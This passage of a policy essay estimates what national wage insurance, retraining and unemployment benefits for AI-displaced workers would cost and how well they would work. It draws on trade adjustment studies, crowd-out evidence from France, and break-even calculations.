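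Other critics doubt that Congress would pass a universal program, or that it should. The Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock* concludes from TAA that the country needs a universal retraining program and that such a program is always out of reach. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that past safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of workers idle.

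Some evidence supports part of that worry. Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. But Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Both findings could be right, because the effect of searching harder depends on how many jobs are open.

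### What a severe shock would cost

TAA was cheap because few people used it. From 2009 to 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers, about $27,000 each. If AI displaced 1.6 million people a year and all received help at that cost per person, the program would cost about $43 billion a year. If only half used it, as with TAA, it would cost about $22 billion.

Horwitz and Moller propose taxes that could cover either sum. They estimate that taxing investment income more like wages would raise roughly $40 billion a year. They would also end the rule that wipes out the tax on an asset's past gains when someone inherits it, and cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that one way of doing so could raise more than $200 billion over a decade. But this revenue would have to pay for the schools and apprenticeships in their plan too.

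Dynan and colleagues model a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any time, compared with the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing job losses they attribute to the China shock between 2000 and 2007. Roughly half would count as unemployed. Paying those 1.5 million people the average benefit of $5,031 a quarter for a year would cost about $30 billion. The rest would have stopped looking for work, so they would get nothing from ordinary unemployment insurance or wage insurance.

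Growth from AI would help pay for this, though more slowly than people might expect. In the same scenario, federal debt after 30 years is about 126 percent of GDP. That is 49 percentage points lower than the official projection of 175 percent but still higher than today's 101 percent, and the estimate doesn't include the cost of any new help for workers.

Who funds a program also affects whether it seems fair. Under wage insurance, two coworkers on the same salary could take home different amounts because one used to earn more. Dynan and colleagues suggest addressing that complaint by taxing employed workers, so that recipients would have paid for their insurance.

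Another possibility is to charge employers more for layoffs. They already pay more into unemployment insurance when they lay people off, but AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that caps often limit the increase. Without the caps, an insurer that replaced its claims department with AI would cover more of the cost of those layoffs, and officials would not have to prove that AI was the reason. Struggling firms would also pay more, when they could least afford it.

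### Jobs taken from other applicants

RTAA was so small that crowd-out hardly affected the comparison between workers on either side of age 50, and Hyman and colleagues could reasonably ignore it. Crowd-out would matter a great deal in a national program.

An ordinary trial can show a gain even when a program doesn't increase the number of people who find work. In a hypothetical town, 43 of every 100 job seekers normally find work within six months. A program helps half of them, and 23 of those 50 find work, compared with 20 of the 50 who got no help. A trial comparing the two groups would report a gain of 6 percentage points, but the total is still 43 because the program only changed who got the jobs.

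To detect this, researchers have to vary the program across whole towns. Bruno Crépon and four colleagues did so in France, in a 2013 study called *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They tested intensive help finding a job for educated young people who had been unemployed for at least six months. One lottery decided what share of eligible job seekers in each area would get an offer, from none to all, and a second decided which people would get one. The researchers could then compare people without offers in two kinds of areas, those where many others had offers and those where nobody did.

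Eight months later, people offered the program were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. The advantage soon faded, and part of it had come at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no offer. This effect was worst where the job market was weak and where these young people competed mainly with other educated workers. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

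Office workers displaced by AI would be in much the same position. Former claims processors, bookkeepers and customer service staff would apply for many of the same remaining jobs while employers are hiring slowly. New graduates would probably lose out, because they have no old wage to insure. A 52-year-old with wage insurance can accept $40,000 and live on $45,000, while a 23-year-old applying for the same job gets only the $40,000. The program would then worsen young workers' job prospects, the one employment problem that already shows up clearly where AI exposure is highest.

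RTAA's effect was no smaller in counties with high unemployment, but this offers limited reassurance because the result covers only eligible workers. It would look the same if each of them had taken a job that would otherwise have gone to another local worker.

Crowd-out is smaller where employers can't fill their jobs, because a new applicant then fills a post that would have stayed empty. Two of Anthropic's suggestions would push people toward such jobs. One is federal money for states that make licensed occupations easier to enter, and the other is a higher benefit for people who take jobs in understaffed fields such as health care, education and child care. Large training programs also need enough unfilled jobs for their graduates. If several hundred thousand former office workers qualified as medical assistants in the same few years, many would compete with one another.

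### Lower wage offers

A national program could also affect what employers pay. RTAA was too small, and its payments too private, to do that. If every displaced worker qualified, employers would know that the program covered part of most experienced applicants' pay.

Suppose a hospital would offer the claims processor $40,000, which wage insurance would raise to $45,000. If it offers $38,000 instead, her insurance payment rises from $5,000 to $6,000 and she receives $44,000. The hospital saves $2,000, she loses $1,000, and the government pays the other $1,000. Because she loses only half of the cut, she is less likely to refuse the job over it. Hospitals that badly need staff would still have to compete for her, but an employer with 30 applicants per opening would have much less reason to.

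In *Equilibrium Policy Experiments and the Evaluation of Social Programs* (2004), Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith simulated opening Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, a supplement for single parents leaving welfare, to everyone eligible. They used a model of the whole job market, after checking that it reproduced the results of the original trial. In the simulation, wages fell for people receiving the supplement, other unemployed workers lost jobs to them, and some people stayed on welfare longer to qualify. Together, these effects changed the conclusion about whether the program was worth its cost.

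This is a simulation, and the workers were single parents in the 1990s. Still, it suggests that governments shouldn't simply multiply the results of a small program, even one as successful as that trial.

### How far the gains could shrink

RTAA's budget figures allow a rough calculation of how much crowd-out a national program could absorb. Hyman and colleagues estimate a cost of $3,119 per eligible worker and savings of $10,818. If the payments stayed the same but the gains got smaller, the program would stop paying for itself once they had shrunk by

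$$1 - \frac{3{,}119}{10{,}818} \approx 71\%$$

The government could still break even if 71 of every 100 extra jobs were taken from other people who then drew the same benefits and paid the same lower taxes. That is a large margin, but it depends on TAA's long unemployment benefits.

More than half of the $10,818 comes from unemployment benefits the government didn't have to pay. Ordinary benefits last only 26 weeks, and everyone in the study had already gone at least one full quarter without pay, so they would have had about one quarter of benefits left. Wage insurance raised employment by at most 17 percentage points at any time, so it would have saved at most 17 percent of a quarter's benefit, or about $860 per worker, instead of the $6,300 in the published calculation. In Hyman and colleagues' model, wage insurance shortens time out of work almost as much without TAA's long benefits, so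 the extra tax of about $4,500 would probably be roughly the same.

The effect may also have been smaller than the main estimate. If the four-year gain was $10,000 rather than $18,260, and the savings shrink in proportion, they fall by 45 percent. The table combines these changes. Its last row is for the analyst whose pay falls from $95,000 to $60,000, with a maximum of $10,000 a year and no salary limit.

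| Version | Cost per eligible worker | Savings per eligible worker | How far the gains could shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $3,120 | $10,820 | 71% |
| Smaller effect | $3,120 | $5,920 | 47% |
| Ordinary 26-week benefits | $3,120 | $5,350 | 42% |
| Smaller effect and 26-week benefits | $3,120 | $2,930 | Already short by $190 |
| Analyst, higher limits, 26-week benefits | $10,770 | $10,300 | Already short by $470 |

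The analyst's row uses assumptions that favor the program. It assumes that her earnings gain is as large relative to her old pay as it was for factory workers, although she is more likely to have savings and to hold out for a better offer even without the program. It also uses the main estimate of the effect. With the smaller estimate, the government would recover only about half of what it spent.

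RTAA may have cost only about $700 per eligible worker because so few people collected, and even the smallest savings in the table would cover that several times over. A national program would probably cost more per eligible worker, because officials would advertise it, workers would hear about it from laid-off colleagues, and a larger share would collect.

A program can be worthwhile without breaking even. With the smaller effect and ordinary benefits, the government would spend a net $190 to deliver almost $3,000 to the average eligible worker. If crowd-out cancelled 40 percent of the savings, the net cost would rise to about $1,400. That is still cheap compared with most help for adults, although the people who missed out on jobs would bear losses that don't appear in the budget. Congress should set aside money for the payments in advance and not count on the savings to cover them.

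### When many occupations shrink together

In the worst of Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios, AI permanently reduces the number of people in work by 6 percent, or about 10 million, over three decades. All of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. A claims processor could still take a lower-paid job if she found one, but so many others would be looking that wage insurance would mostly affect who was hired first. Training would have the same effect, except in occupations that were still growing.

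The case for unemployment benefits gets stronger if AI displacement makes jobs scarce. The usual objection is that generous benefits lead people to search less, but society loses little from this when jobs are scarce, because one person's extra effort mostly takes a job from somebody else. Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez showed in 2018, in research that Dynan and colleagues cite, that the best level of benefits is higher when jobs are scarce.

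Benefits tied to old wages become harder to defend as the years pass. After five years without work, a former analyst would still receive more than a former claims processor, and both would receive more than a graduate who never found a job. Anthropic suggests moving benefits toward a common level as extensions lengthen. Marinescu (2025) similarly argues in *Resilient by Design* that workers need insurance against lost income if AI unemployment is short-lived, and a guaranteed income if it becomes large and lasting.

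In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues describe, 39 percent thought the best response to a world with very little human work was a public program offering a paid job to anyone who wanted one, while 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult. Representative Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect (2026), calls for a mass employment program paid for by AI. Edwards more modestly suggests letting unemployed workers choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service program.

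Unlike wage insurance and training, public jobs add to the number of jobs, which is an advantage when work is scarce. But they can draw people away from private employers who need them, and the government has to find useful work for everyone who signs up. None of the trade adjustment studies tested a public jobs program.

Dynan and colleagues also mention abolishing payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent, or about $7,500 a year for the claims processor. That wouldn't save her job from software that costs $10,000 and replaces a worker who costs $71,000, but it might persuade a hospital to hire one more person at its front desk.

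Anthropic also says it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached recession levels, provided the rules applied to every company. Slower displacement would help more than any change to wage insurance or training, because some workers would retire and young people would choose other fields before the jobs disappeared. Nobody has worked out how regulators would set the pace, and they would have difficulty deciding which job losses AI caused, as TAA did with trade.

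Governments also need a signal for when to move from one kind of help to the next. Several plans use the unemployment rate, which could fail in the case they are meant for. In Dynan and colleagues' worst scenario, the rate rises by only 2 percentage points because many displaced workers stop looking for a job and no longer count as unemployed. Starting from 5 percent, it would reach 7 percent, too low to trigger the full 52 weeks of benefits in Wyden's bill or Anthropic's second set of measures. A trigger based on the share of working-age people with jobs would pick up those losses if officials adjusted it for an aging population.
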